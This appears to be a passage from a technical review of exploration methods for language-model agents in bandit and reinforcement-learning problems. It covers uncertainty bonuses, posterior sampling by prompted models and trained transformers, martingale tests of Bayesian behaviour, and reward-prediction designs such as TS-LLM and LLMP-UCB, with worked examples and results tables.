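With the other models included, epistemic variance did better than total variance more often at higher base rates. It had the lower mean regret in all six comparisons (three models and two values of $\alpha$) at a base rate of 0.7, in four at 0.6, and in only one at 0.5. Its worst case was Llama at 0.5 with $\alpha=5$, where its mean regret was 0.153, barely better than pressing at random, compared with 0.066 for total variance.

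### Why total variance misleads

A reward of 0 or 1 with mean $m$ has variance $m(1-m)$. At a base rate of 0.7, the best button has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16, while the others have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24. Even an agent that knew these values exactly would give the worse buttons a larger bonus. With $\alpha=2$, the best button scores $0.8+0.32=1.12$ and the others score $0.6+0.48=1.08$, so the best one narrowly wins. With $\alpha=5$, the best button scores 1.6 and the others score 1.8, so the agent permanently prefers a worse button, and more data makes it more certain to do so.

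At 0.6, the scores with $\alpha=5$ are tied at 1.75. Jayasekera and colleagues show a run from this setting in which the agent never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds, even though that button had the highest predicted reward throughout. At 0.5, all the buttons have a variance of 0.24 and the distortion disappears, which fits the better results for total variance there. Below 0.5, a range Jayasekera and colleagues didn't test, the best button would have the *larger* variance, so the noise would push the agent towards it.

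Noise can't explain all the failures, though, because total variance with $\alpha=5$ also had suffix failures in 70% of Qwen2.5-14B's runs at 0.5. Another possible cause is that the formula $m(1-m)$ contains no count of presses, so the whole score depends on the predicted mean. With $\alpha=5$, the score is highest at a predicted mean of 0.6, so the agent presses whichever button has a predicted mean closest to 0.6. Like a greedy agent, it has no reason to return to a button with an unlucky start.

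### Does UCB1's guarantee apply?

Epistemic variance depends on the number of times an arm has been pulled, $n$, but adding it to the mean doesn't produce UCB1. UCB1's bonus shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, while an arm's epistemic variance shrinks roughly as $1/n$. An ideal Bayesian's estimate of that variance from one imagined pull shrinks even faster, as $1/n^2$. Neither the variance nor this estimate contains UCB1's $\ln t$ term, so the bonus of a neglected arm never grows. Jayasekera and colleagues note the faster decline and use larger values of $\alpha$ to compensate, but a larger constant still doesn't make a neglected arm's bonus grow.

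*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that choose between two arms with 0-or-1 rewards. Each agent scores an arm by any number within $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ of its average reward over $n$ pulls, then picks the arm with the higher score. If $\eta$ is constant, there is a fixed positive probability that all but a few pulls go to the worse arm, however long the run, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. A larger $\eta$ makes this failure exponentially rarer, and UCB1 avoids it because its $\eta$ effectively grows with $\ln t$ over rounds $t$.

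The epistemic-variance rule falls into this class if the predictions come from exact Bayesian inference with a uniform prior. The predicted mean is then within $1/n$ of the average reward and the bonus is at most $\alpha/(4n)$, so $\eta/n$ bounds both for some constant $\eta$. UCB1's logarithmic regret guarantee doesn't apply, and the expected regret is linear.

In the running example, with $\alpha=2$ and one imagined pull, B scores 0.52 and A scores 0.50, so the agent pulls B. If that pull fails, B's score drops to 0.41 and the agent will probably never try it again, which is how the greedy agent got stuck on A.

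Oddly, the agents in the buttons test had the opposite problem. At a base rate of 0.6 with $\alpha=5$, Qwen2.5-14B's agent had a mean regret of 0.105, which means it spent about 105 of its 200 presses on the four worse buttons, or about 26 on each. After 26 presses, an exact Bayesian's epistemic variance would give a bonus of about 0.04, and the estimate from one imagined press would give about 0.0015. Both are far too small to offset a reward gap of 0.2.

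So the language model's estimates probably differed a lot from those of the ideal Bayesian in the theory. Its predictions may have moved too much after a single imagined reward, which the KL filter can't always catch. Random error in the estimates, or predicted means that were too close together, could also have made the agent switch buttons. Any of these would help explain why no run got stuck, but would also mean that part of the exploration came from errors in the estimates.

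A more principled rule would multiply the square root of the epistemic variance by $\sqrt{\ln t}$, which gives roughly the shape of UCB1's bonus. It would also need more than one imagined pull per estimate, because the square root of the one-pull estimate shrinks as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Other ways to split the uncertainty

Earlier work split the uncertainty of language models differently, and some of it uses the same terms for different quantities. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) adds different clarifications to an ambiguous question. It treats disagreement between the resulting answers as aleatoric uncertainty, and the average uncertainty left after clarification as mostly epistemic. The paper notes that this departs from the traditional definition. This split makes sense for a question like "Who won the cup?",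 where the user may have meant any of several cups.

The clarification method would fail in a bandit because an action like pressing the blue button has no ambiguity to clarify, so the aleatoric part would be close to zero. All the randomness of the reward would count as epistemic, and the bonus would never shrink, just as with total variance. Jayasekera and colleagues raise a related objection to a method by Ling and colleagues, which does use a Bayesian model but swaps the epistemic and aleatoric labels, so that the mutual information counts as aleatoric.

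The martingale posterior is more similar to the imagined query, but the language model generates a long sequence of future data instead of one observation. Fitting a simple statistical model to the real and generated data together gives one possible value of its parameters, and repeating this many times gives a distribution over those values. Generation is slow because each new observation depends on the ones before it, and Jayasekera and colleagues cite evidence that language models' predictions stop matching Bayesian inference over long sequences.

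They also found that the result depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. On a logistic regression problem with Qwen2.5-14B, the distance between this method's total uncertainty and the language model's own was 1.0 with a cubic model and 7.8 with a kernel model. On another dataset, the kernel model was the closest of the four they tried. This is less of a problem for a simple bandit, where the obvious statistical model is a single success rate per arm. Imagining many pulls would also recover nearly all of the epistemic variance that a single imagined pull misses, provided the language model's predictions stay Bayesian for that long.

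Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, use the model's internal activations instead. They identify the 20 attention heads (components that move information between words) that matter most for learning a task from examples. They sum those heads' outputs at the end of the prompt, insert the resulting vector about a third of the way through the network, and measure the entropy of the new prediction. The vector is meant to represent the task the model has inferred, so it stands in for one draw of $\theta$. The entropy is their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest of the total uncertainty is epistemic. Unlike the imagined-query method, this gives no bound. Entropy under a single $\theta$ can exceed the total, which would make the epistemic part negative.

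Chung and colleagues tested the split by corrupting a growing share of the labels in the prompt, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty, or by making the question increasingly unlike the examples, which should leave it unchanged. With LLaMA2-70B on a vocabulary quiz, their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of corrupted labels, compared with 0.73 for total entropy. Its correlation with the question's difference from the examples was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for total entropy. With Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate hardly differed from total entropy, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.74 for corrupted labels and 0.289 and 0.295 for the question's difference from the examples.

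Chung and colleagues also applied Jayasekera and colleagues' method to synthetic problems, using models of several sizes. In large models, corrupting the labels mainly raised the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, while asking unfamiliar questions mainly raised the epistemic part. In small models, both parts moved together with either change. A UCB bonus based on a small model's epistemic part could therefore still send the agent back to buttons that are merely noisy.

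## Posterior sampling by language models and transformers

Thompson sampling explores through random draws from the posterior, so it doesn't need an exploration bonus. Language models readily produce random samples, but Thompson sampling requires samples that vary widely for an option the agent has hardly tried and narrowly for one it knows well. To get such samples, some researchers assign the steps of a posterior-sampling algorithm to prompted language models. Others train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to choose actions with the same probabilities as Thompson sampling.

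### Drawing a whole environment

In most tasks, unlike in a bandit, an action affects the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. At the start, the agent doesn't know these rewards and probabilities.

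Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) extends Thompson sampling to such problems. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, describe an agent that acts in episodes of fixed length:

1. Draw one complete environment, with all its rewards and transition probabilities, from the posterior.
2. Work out the best policy for that environment.
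3. Follow this policy for the whole episode.
4. Update the posterior with everything the agent observed.

The agent keeps the same draw for a whole episode because some discoveries take several steps. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem, the agent starts at the downstream end of a river, where it can repeatedly collect a reward of 0.005. The upstream end gives a reward of 1, but each attempt to swim one stage upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. An agent that drew a new environment at every step might keep turning back halfway. If the agent keeps a draw with a large reward upstream, it continues swimming and has a good chance of finding out whether the reward is there.

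Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, posterior sampling has cumulative regret of order at most $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors and a term that matters only when $K$ is small. No algorithm has a better rate in the worst case. The bound holds for any prior, with regret averaged over environments drawn from that prior. The first bound, from Osband and colleagues, was larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$. These guarantees assume that the agent draws exactly from the posterior and plans perfectly for each draw, which is rarely possible outside small problems.

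### Three prompted models

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) assigned the steps of posterior sampling to three prompted language models, without instructing any of them to explore. The "posterior" is a text that describes what the agent knows about the environment and how uncertain that knowledge is. One model uses the text to write a description of a single plausible version of the environment. A second model chooses the actions that would be best if that version were true. After the episode, a third model revises the text based on what happened.

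For the two arms in the running example, the text might give Beta(51, 51) for arm A's success rate and Beta(2, 2) for arm B's. The first model's samples would then need standard deviations of about 0.05 for A and 0.22 for B. Its prompt tells it to return a sample, not just the mean. A program could draw these samples more reliably, but a text can also describe uncertainty that has no convenient formula, such as uncertainty about which of several faults explains a customer's complaint.

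In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue for building agents this way in general, partly because it makes them easier to interpret. When such an agent fails, its designers can check which of the three steps went wrong.

Arumugam and Griffiths compared their agent with three others. Reflexion has a model write advice to itself after each episode. An in-context reinforcement learning agent shows a model its past episodes, or a random selection of them. In-Context Policy Iteration uses a model to predict the results of each action and picks the action with the best predicted results. All the agents used GPT-4o except where the table lists another model.

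| Task | Length | Trials | Regret of the posterior-sampling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five buttons (0.6 against 0.4) | 100 rounds | 20 | Lower than Thompson sampling's at the best temperature |
| Customer service | 20 turns | 20 | No baseline significantly better; far lower than the baselines' with a corrected prior |
| RiverSwim, 3 states | 6 steps per episode | 40 | Nearly linear with GPT-4o; similar to exact PSRL with o1-mini |
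| RiverSwim, 4 states | 20 steps per episode | – | Linear, even with o1-mini |
| Combination lock | 8 attempts | 20 | Lower than all baselines |
| Wordle | 6 attempts | 40 | Lower than all baselines |

In the button task, the third model kept count of the rewards and the second had little trouble picking the button with the highest sampled value. The weak point was the first model's sampling. At a temperature of 1 or below, it often favoured whichever button had the most successes so far, which made the agent close to greedy. Arumugam and Griffiths expect regret to become linear in longer runs at these settings. At a temperature of 1.2, the agent behaved more like Thompson sampling and had lower regret over 100 rounds, though they warn against reading much into 20 trials. A higher temperature makes every draw more random, so it can't fully correct draws with the wrong spread.

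In the customer service task, the agent asked questions or suggested solutions until a simulated customer's problem was solved. GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities, and sometimes the true solution wasn't on the list. PSRL has no way to handle this, but none of the baselines did significantly better. Arumugam and Griffiths then gave GPT-4o the true solution as one possibility and let it choose its probability. With this prior, the agent did far better than the baselines. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the baselines had no list certain to contain the answer.

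The combination lock has a code of three different digits, which gives 720 possibilities, and the answer in Wordle is a five-letter word. In both games the agent learns after each digit or letter whether it is correct, in the wrong place or absent, and its prior is uniform over all valid codes or words. It doesn't need to track every state, because the code or word determines everything else. In-Context Policy Iteration never earned a reward in these games and ended up acting at random. Reflexion's early advice was mostly to try untested digits or letters, with no plan for doing so. Using DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved all the agents in Wordle, but the best baseline with R1 still wasn't significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

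### Where the prompted version failed

GPT-4o failed on RiverSwim because it misread probabilities in the posterior sample, sometimes swapping two numbers, and planned badly even when the sample was accurate. Occasionally the updated text also left out a transition, and learning stopped if the route upstream depended on that transition. Switching to o1-mini, an early reasoning model, reduced regret to about that of exact PSRL. The same switch hardly changed Reflexion, which stopped trying to swim upstream and collected the small reward instead, and it made the in-context agent worse.

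Adding one more state to the river brought the failure back. The text still contained correct counts, but the draws kept giving noticeable probability to nonexistent transitions and rewards. The planning model also again favored the small reward. Arumugam and Griffiths expect stronger models to solve this, as o1-mini did with three states. Exact PSRL handles the problem easily, though, so the prompted version makes most sense where nobody can write down the exact posterior.

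Another weakness comes from Thompson sampling itself, which only takes actions that could be the best. In one Wordle game, each guess therefore had to keep the letters the agent had already found, so it could test only two new letters at a time. A guess with five new letters couldn't have won but would have revealed more.

The problem is clearer in an 11-armed bandit where one of the first ten arms pays 1 and the other nine pay nothing. The last arm pays $1/(2k)$, where $k$ is the number of the winning arm, so one pull of it identifies the winner. Thompson sampling never pulls this arm, because it can't be the best one, and wastes an average of 4.5 pulls if each of the first ten arms is equally likely to be the winner. Arumugam and Griffiths also built an agent that uses information-directed sampling, with language models estimating the expected regret and information gain of each action.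 This agent pulled the informative arm first, which is the optimal strategy, and it also beat the posterior-sampling agent on the combination lock.

*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) uses a similar idea to train robots. The method samples a prompt for the robot's policy, and a vision-language model uses the results to refine the distribution of prompts. This is a looser form of posterior sampling because the distribution is over ways of acting rather than possible environments.

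### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to produce the right action probabilities directly. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns from many simulated problems. Each training example pairs a history of actions and rewards from one problem with that problem's best action, which the network learns to predict from the history. After training, the weights stay fixed. In a new problem, DPT takes the history so far as input, gives a probability for each action and draws its next action from those probabilities.

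Nothing in the training mentions exploration, but an ideal DPT would be doing Thompson sampling. Suppose that the training problems are two-armed bandits with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among all the histories with 50 successes in 100 pulls of arm A and one success in two pulls of arm B, B is the better arm in half. The training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these frequencies, so an ideal network would choose B half the time, as Thompson sampling does. In general,

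$$\pi(a\mid D) = P(a \text{ is the best arm}\mid D),$$

where $D$ is the history, $\pi(a\mid D)$ is the network's probability of choosing arm $a$, and the distribution of training problems serves as the prior.

The proof by Lee and colleagues has two main conditions. The network must match its training distribution exactly, and the actions in the training histories must depend only on what had happened so far. If an expert who knew the best arm had chosen the actions, they would reveal which arm was best. In problems with several steps per episode, the network must also take its own earlier actions in the episode as input, so that it acts on one consistent sample from the posterior. The version of DPT in their experiments omits this input.

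On 200 five-armed bandit test problems with normally distributed rewards, DPT's average cumulative regret over 500 rounds matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. It also worked well at noise levels that hadn't occurred in training. In another experiment, the arms' rewards depended linearly on a few hidden features, and the training histories came from a version of Thompson sampling that didn't use this linear structure. DPT had much lower regret than the algorithm that produced its training data, and nearly matched a linear UCB algorithm that was given the features.

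The result has influenced later work. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) includes DPT in a broader theory of learning to act from supervised examples, and *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) still explains this kind of training as implicit posterior sampling. But matching the regret of Thompson sampling is weak evidence for that explanation, because UCB matched it too.

### Two properties of a posterior sampler

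*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the posterior-sampling explanation directly. The paper calls a network a posterior sampler if its action probabilities can be reproduced by combining some prior with some fixed rule for acting once the unknown parameters are known. Any such network must have two properties.

First, histories with the same sufficient statistic must lead to the same action probabilities. A sufficient statistic summarizes the history without losing any information about the unknown parameters. For 0-or-1 rewards, it consists of the number of pulls and successes for each arm, so the order of the results must not matter. For normally distributed rewards with known noise, each arm's number of pulls and total reward are enough. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 then carry the same information about an arm's mean as two rewards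 of 0.5.

The second is the martingale property, which means that an agent's probabilities shouldn't change on average when it imagines future rewards. In the running example, Thompson sampling pulls arm B with probability 0.5. If the agent imagines pulling B once more, it predicts success and failure with equal probability. The probability of choosing B would rise to 0.68 after a success and fall to 0.32 after a failure, and these average 0.5. If the two values were 0.75 and 0.35, the average would be 0.55, so imagined rewards alone would have made the agent more confident in B. Jayasekera and colleagues used a version of this check, with a single imagined answer, to filter their queries.

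### Testing trained networks

Chen and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on three kinds of bandit. Two had five arms and histories of up to 500 pulls, with normally distributed rewards in one and rewards of 0 or 1 in the other. The third had ten arms, histories of up to 200 pulls, and rewards that depended linearly on two features. The histories came either from the network's own play or from another policy.

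To test the first property, Chen and colleagues compared the network's action probabilities for 5,000 histories with its probabilities for altered copies of those histories. One alteration sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward. The other kept each arm's average but replaced each reward with that average plus random noise. They couldn't use the second alteration with 0-or-1 rewards.

The martingale test requires a network that can generate rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants of DPT. DPT′ predicts the best arm and that arm's reward. GDPT imitates runs of Thompson sampling by predicting the next arm and reward at each step. From one starting history in each setting, the network generated 5,000 continuations of 50 to 450 pulls. The test compared the average action probabilities at the end of the continuations with those at the start.

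| Network | Altered histories: tests failed | Imagined futures: tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | – |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Many of the $p$-values were below $10^{-300}$, so chance can't explain the failures. But with 5,000 samples, even a small shift gives a tiny $p$-value. The $p$-values can be converted into the size of the average shift, measured in standard deviations of the individual shifts. For DPT, this was at least 0.27 in every test with normally distributed or 0-or-1 rewards and above 0.5 in many, but only 0.08 in the weakest linear test. The smallest shifts, about 0.05 or less, were in GDPT's imagined futures with 0-or-1 rewards, after GDPT had made 50 pulls itself. Because these figures are relative to the spread of the individual shifts, even a shift of 0.5 could be a small change in probability.

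Some of the tests are also harsher than they look because their inputs differ from the training data. The replacement noise had a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 in training. The difference wouldn't affect an exact posterior sampler, but the network wasn't trained on rewards that noisy. Sorting a history by reward also produces an input unlike those in training. These tests show that the networks haven't learned a general rule for summarising histories, but they don't show how the networks behave on ordinary histories.

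The martingale test has a different problem when applied to DPT′, which would probably fail it even with perfect training. DPT′ learns to predict the best arm's reward, so when it simulates a pull of B, it predicts the reward as though B were the best arm. In the running example, an ideal DPT′ would simulate a success for B more than two-thirds of the time instead of half. After a simulated pull of B, its probability of choosing B would average about 57%. GDPT's failures are better evidence, because its training rewards came from ordinary pulls.

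Chen and colleagues also made DPT and DPT′ ignore the order of the history. Sorting the history then had no effect, as the design guaranteed. Both networks still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test, so sensitivity to order is not the main cause of these failures.

Despite these failures, GDPT explored well. With normally distributed rewards, its cumulative regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, although their action probabilities differed measurably.

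### General language models

The martingale test comes from earlier work on language models that had no special training for bandits. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model could generate results for the other 50 to help the company decide whether to stop early. Generating them adds no information, so on average it shouldn't change the model's prediction for the next patient. If it does, the prediction depends on how many results the model has already generated.

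Falck and colleagues compared Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with an exact Bayesian model on simulated data. When the models were given 50 binary outcomes and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian. GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were much more common with 100 generated outcomes. On normally distributed data, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diseases in words.

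Small errors are enough to explain why longer sequences do worse. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

Falck and colleagues also measured epistemic uncertainty with a martingale posterior, built from many generated continuations. If a model is Bayesian, the posterior's spread should shrink at a known rate as the number of real observations grows. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. The larger GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. These are old models, and the results may not hold for current ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which extends this approach, explains that predictions with the martingale property imply a hidden parameter and a distribution over it, even if they aren't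 fully exchangeable. Without the property, such a distribution may not exist.

### When the violations matter

An agent can explore well without being a posterior sampler. UCB1, for example, has a logarithmic regret guarantee but would fail the martingale test. In the running example, it is certain to choose B now, but enough imagined failures would make it switch back to A, so its average future probability of choosing B is below 1. An agent that always chooses arms uniformly at random has linear regret, yet it passes both tests because its probabilities never change, and it even fits Chen and colleagues' definition of a posterior sampler.

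GDPT's errors add little to its regret because it acts only on real histories. If its probabilities are slightly off in one round, the next real reward corrects them.

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) and *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) instead describe an agent that derives its posterior from a model's predictions. For each arm, the model generates every reward the agent hasn't observed, adding each to the history before generating the next. The agent then picks the arm with the highest average over observed and generated rewards. If the model's predictions are Bayesian, the average of a long generated sequence is a draw from the posterior, so the agent is doing Thompson sampling.

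If the predictions drift, the draws are wrong even though no real reward has changed. In the running example, drift that added 0.1 to all of arm B's generated averages would make the agent pull B about 65% of the time instead of half. Generating more rewards reduces the random noise in each average but gives the drift more time to build up. This favours methods that imagine very few future rewards, such as the one Jayasekera and colleagues use, which imagines only one.

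Approximately Bayesian predictions can still be good enough for choosing arms. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* proves that the error in the model's posterior samples, and the regret it causes, are bounded by how much worse the model predicts than the best possible predictor. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model's total prediction score can stay close to a Bayesian predictor's even when its predictions depend on the order of the examples.

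Measuring epistemic uncertainty is more demanding than making a single prediction. After 100 pulls, the posterior for arm A's success rate has a standard deviation of only 0.05. A drift of five percentage points hardly affects the accuracy of a single prediction, but it is as large as the uncertainty the agent is trying to measure.

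## Sampled reward predictions inside classical bandit algorithms

Simulating future rewards with a language model takes many calls, and errors can build up. An approach that needs less computation is to have the model predict an arm's reward and use the randomness in its predictions to explore. The model only predicts rewards from past examples, while a conventional algorithm picks the arm.

### Temperature as a source of exploration

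Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, present this idea as a form of Thompson sampling, which they call TS-LLM. Each arm comes with a few numbers that describe it (its features), and a round goes like this:

1. For each arm, show the model the features and rewards of all earlier pulls, followed by this arm's features, and ask for the missing reward.
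2. Pull the arm with the highest answer.
3. Add the result to the history.

The temperature starts high, so the answers vary and the agent explores. It then falls over the run, and the agent becomes greedier.

Thompson sampling requires the answers to vary more for an unfamiliar arm than for a familiar one, and changing the temperature can't create that difference. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model's answers for an arm follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, which changes the standard deviation to $s\sqrt{T}$. (This is approximate, because models apply the temperature to each token and not to the whole number.) Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 therefore halves the spread for every arm. For Thompson sampling to work in the running example, the model's answers would already have to vary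 more than four times as much for arm B as for arm A.

The prompt doesn't encourage this. It has the model continue a list of noisy rewards, so a perfect predictor would answer with a plausible next reward, noise included. Russo and colleagues warn against this mistake of drawing an outcome instead of a mean. In the synthetic tests of Sun and colleagues, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14. At temperature 1, a perfect predictor's answers would have at least that standard deviation, however often the agent had pulled the arm. The falling temperature suppresses the noise, but it depends only on the round number, not on how much data the agent has about each arm. The same is true of the randomness in DORA Explorer.

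Sun and colleagues found that, on a task with linear rewards, a falling temperature gave lower cumulative regret than any fixed temperature they tried. They used the best schedule from this test in their main synthetic experiments, so the main result for linear rewards slightly overstates the method's performance.

### Exploration by a fixed rule

The second design, RO-LLM, sets the temperature to 0 and takes its randomness from SquareCB, an algorithm by Foster and Rakhlin (2020) that works with any reward predictor. If $\hat r_a$ is the predicted reward of arm $a$ and $\hat r^*$ the highest prediction, the algorithm pulls each arm other than the leader with probability

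$$p_a = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\hat r^* - \hat r_a)}$$

and the leader with the remaining probability. Here $K$ is the number of arms, the usual choice for this constant, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the agent greedier.

This rule uses no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose arm B fails on its next pull, so that its average drops to 1/3, while A's stays at 0.5. With $\gamma = 10$, the rule pulls B 27% of the time, close to Thompson sampling's 32%. If B had the same average after 100 pulls, the rule would still pull it 27% of the time, but Thompson sampling would pull it less than 1% of the time. Foster and Rakhlin still prove a regret guarantee, provided that $\gamma$ is larger for longer runs and that the predictor's squared error stays low over the run, which nothing ensures when the predictor is a language model.

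With many arms and a modest $\gamma$, the rule also wastes many pulls. If there are 16 arms, $\gamma$ is 10 and the best arm beats each of the others by 1, the agent pulls a worse arm 58% of the time even when its predictions are perfect. Sun and colleagues tested $\gamma$ values of 1, 5 and 10. The agent explored far too much at 1. It did best at 10 when rewards were linear, but did better at 5 than at 10 when rewards were the square of a linear function.

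### Results against direct arm selection

Sun and colleagues ran both designs with GPT-3.5-Turbo on bandits with 16 arms and four features per arm. Each method played 10 runs of 100 rounds with each of four kinds of reward: a linear function of the features, the square of that function, its sine, and a random smooth function. The baseline was an agent that chose arms itself, using the prompt from Krishnamurthy and colleagues that had given GPT-3.5 its highest median reward. It had three versions, one without the arms' features and two with the features in different places.

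Both designs had lower cumulative regret than all three baselines on every kind of reward. TS-LLM did better than RO-LLM, though its results varied more between runs. Sun and colleagues attribute this advantage to exploration from the model's random answers, but the waste built into RO-LLM's rule could also explain much of the gap.

The baseline was weak because GPT-3.5 had explored badly in the button task, even with the prompt that worked for GPT-4. The prompt used here also asks for a probability for each arm, the format that made GPT-4 spread its presses over all the buttons. The 2025 preprint includes no conventional bandit algorithm in this comparison, so it can't show whether adding the language model improved on linear UCB alone.

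Two tests with real text compared asking a model to choose directly with asking it to predict rewards for TS-LLM. Both tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3. In one, the agent filled a gap in a passage with one of 10 names, such as "Moscow" or "XML". In the other, it read a product's title and description and picked one of 10 numbered tags, such as 2571. The two methods earned similar rewards with the names, where the model could rely on what the words mean. With the numbered tags, TS-LLM did much better, and its lead grew when there were 30 tags.

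This fits the idea that direct choice fails when the model's background knowledge can't replace exploration. But the direct prompt just asks for the correct tag, without mentioning that more rounds will follow or that trying other tags might be useful. Scoring one tag at a time may also be easier than picking one of 30. Sun and colleagues didn't run TS-LLM at temperature 0 on this dataset, which would have shown how much of its lead came from exploration. TS-LLM also needs one call per arm in every round, or 30 calls where the direct agent makes one.

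More predictions are needed when the feedback is a comparison between two arms instead of a reward. Here, Sun and colleagues have the model predict how likely each of 16 arms is to beat each of 15 randomly drawn opponents. The arm with the highest average becomes the first of the pair, and the arm most likely to beat it becomes the second. This takes 256 predictions per round. The method clearly beat random choice over five runs of 150 rounds, but random choice was the only baseline. The feedback was also unusually reliable, because Sun and colleagues multiplied the reward gaps by 10 before turning them into preferences. As a result, an arm that was better by 0.2 won 88% of its comparisons instead of 55%.

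### Asking the same question several times

TS-LLM asks for one prediction per arm. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, ask for several and use the spread of the answers as an exploration bonus. The idea of getting a distribution from repeated answers comes from LLM Processes, a method by Requeima and colleagues (2024). In each round of the resulting algorithm, LLMP-UCB, the agent sends the same prompt several times for each arm at temperature 0.6. It then pulls the arm with the highest

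$$S(a) = \hat\mu_a + \beta\,\hat\sigma_a,$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the mean of the answers for arm $a$ and $\hat\sigma_a$ their standard deviation. Berdica and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and didn't tune it. In a joint version, each prompt asks for the values of all the arms together.

The formula looks like UCB, but whether it behaves like UCB depends on what the spread measures. The table shows the spread in the running example for three kinds of answer an ideal model could give at temperature 1.

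| What the model gives each time | Spread for A (50 of 100) | Spread for B (1 of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible next reward, 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A plausible success rate | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Its single best estimate | 0 | 0 |

B gets a larger bonus than A only if the model's answers are plausible success rates. If they are plausible rewards, both arms get the same bonus, which never goes away, and if they are best estimates, the agent is greedy. A real model's answers are probably some mixture of the three. Berdica and colleagues acknowledge that the spread includes both epistemic and sampling variance, but LLMP-UCB does not try to separate them, whereas Jayasekera and colleagues do so with an imagined reward.

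More calls don't solve this, because they only estimate the same mixture more precisely. A standard deviation estimated from five answers is typically off by about a third, and one from 100 would be much closer. The temperature also rescales the whole bonus, so choosing it is partly an implicit choice of $\beta$. At temperature 0 the spread disappears, even for an arm that the agent has never tried, and at 0.6 it is about 77% of its value at temperature 1, by the same approximation as before.

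The harm from the mixture depends on the noise. If all arms are equally noisy, the noise weakens the bonus's effect without reversing the order of the arms. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the success rates in the table would cut B's advantage from 0.17 to about 0.05. If some arms are noisier than others, the agent can favour the noisier ones, as it did with total variance in the buttons test. Berdica and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using constant noise or tasks in which each text has one correct label.

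### Results on film recommendations

The first test uses an invented dataset of films, each with a user number, a genre number and a plot description. The agent can leave a film out, recommend it or play it automatically. The table shows cumulative regret, averaged over five runs, for six ways of calculating the reward. Gaussian-process UCB is a version of UCB that can learn nonlinear reward functions.

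| Reward based on | Linear UCB | Thompson sampling | Gaussian-process UCB | Direct choice by model | LLMP-UCB | Joint LLMP-UCB | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability and sentiment of the plot | 10.2 | 14.9 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.6 | 27.6 |
| Whether the plot is comic | 43.2 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 130.4 |
| Numbers, linear | 36.6 | 54.0 | 199.8 | 190.0 | 54.2 | 65.7 | 256.2 |
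| Numbers, odd–even rule | 181.6 | 152.8 | 315.0 | 346.6 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 297.2 |
| Numbers, polynomial | 351.9 | 317.1 | 444.9 | 302.7 | 378.6 | 374.2 | 568.2 |
| Numbers, sines and exponentials | 23.0 | 72.9 | 235.3 | 43.7 | 23.2 | 103.7 | 297.5 |

Predicting rewards often works better than choosing directly, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. LLMP-UCB had far lower regret than direct choice on three of the four numerical rewards. But direct choice beat both versions of LLMP-UCB on the polynomial reward, although the paper states that one of them always does at least as well.

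On all four numerical rewards, a conventional algorithm matched or beat LLMP-UCB, allowing for variation between runs. The language model's clearest advantage was on readability and sentiment, where the joint version's result was 2.6. On comic plots, the language model led linear UCB by less than two standard errors and matched direct choice.

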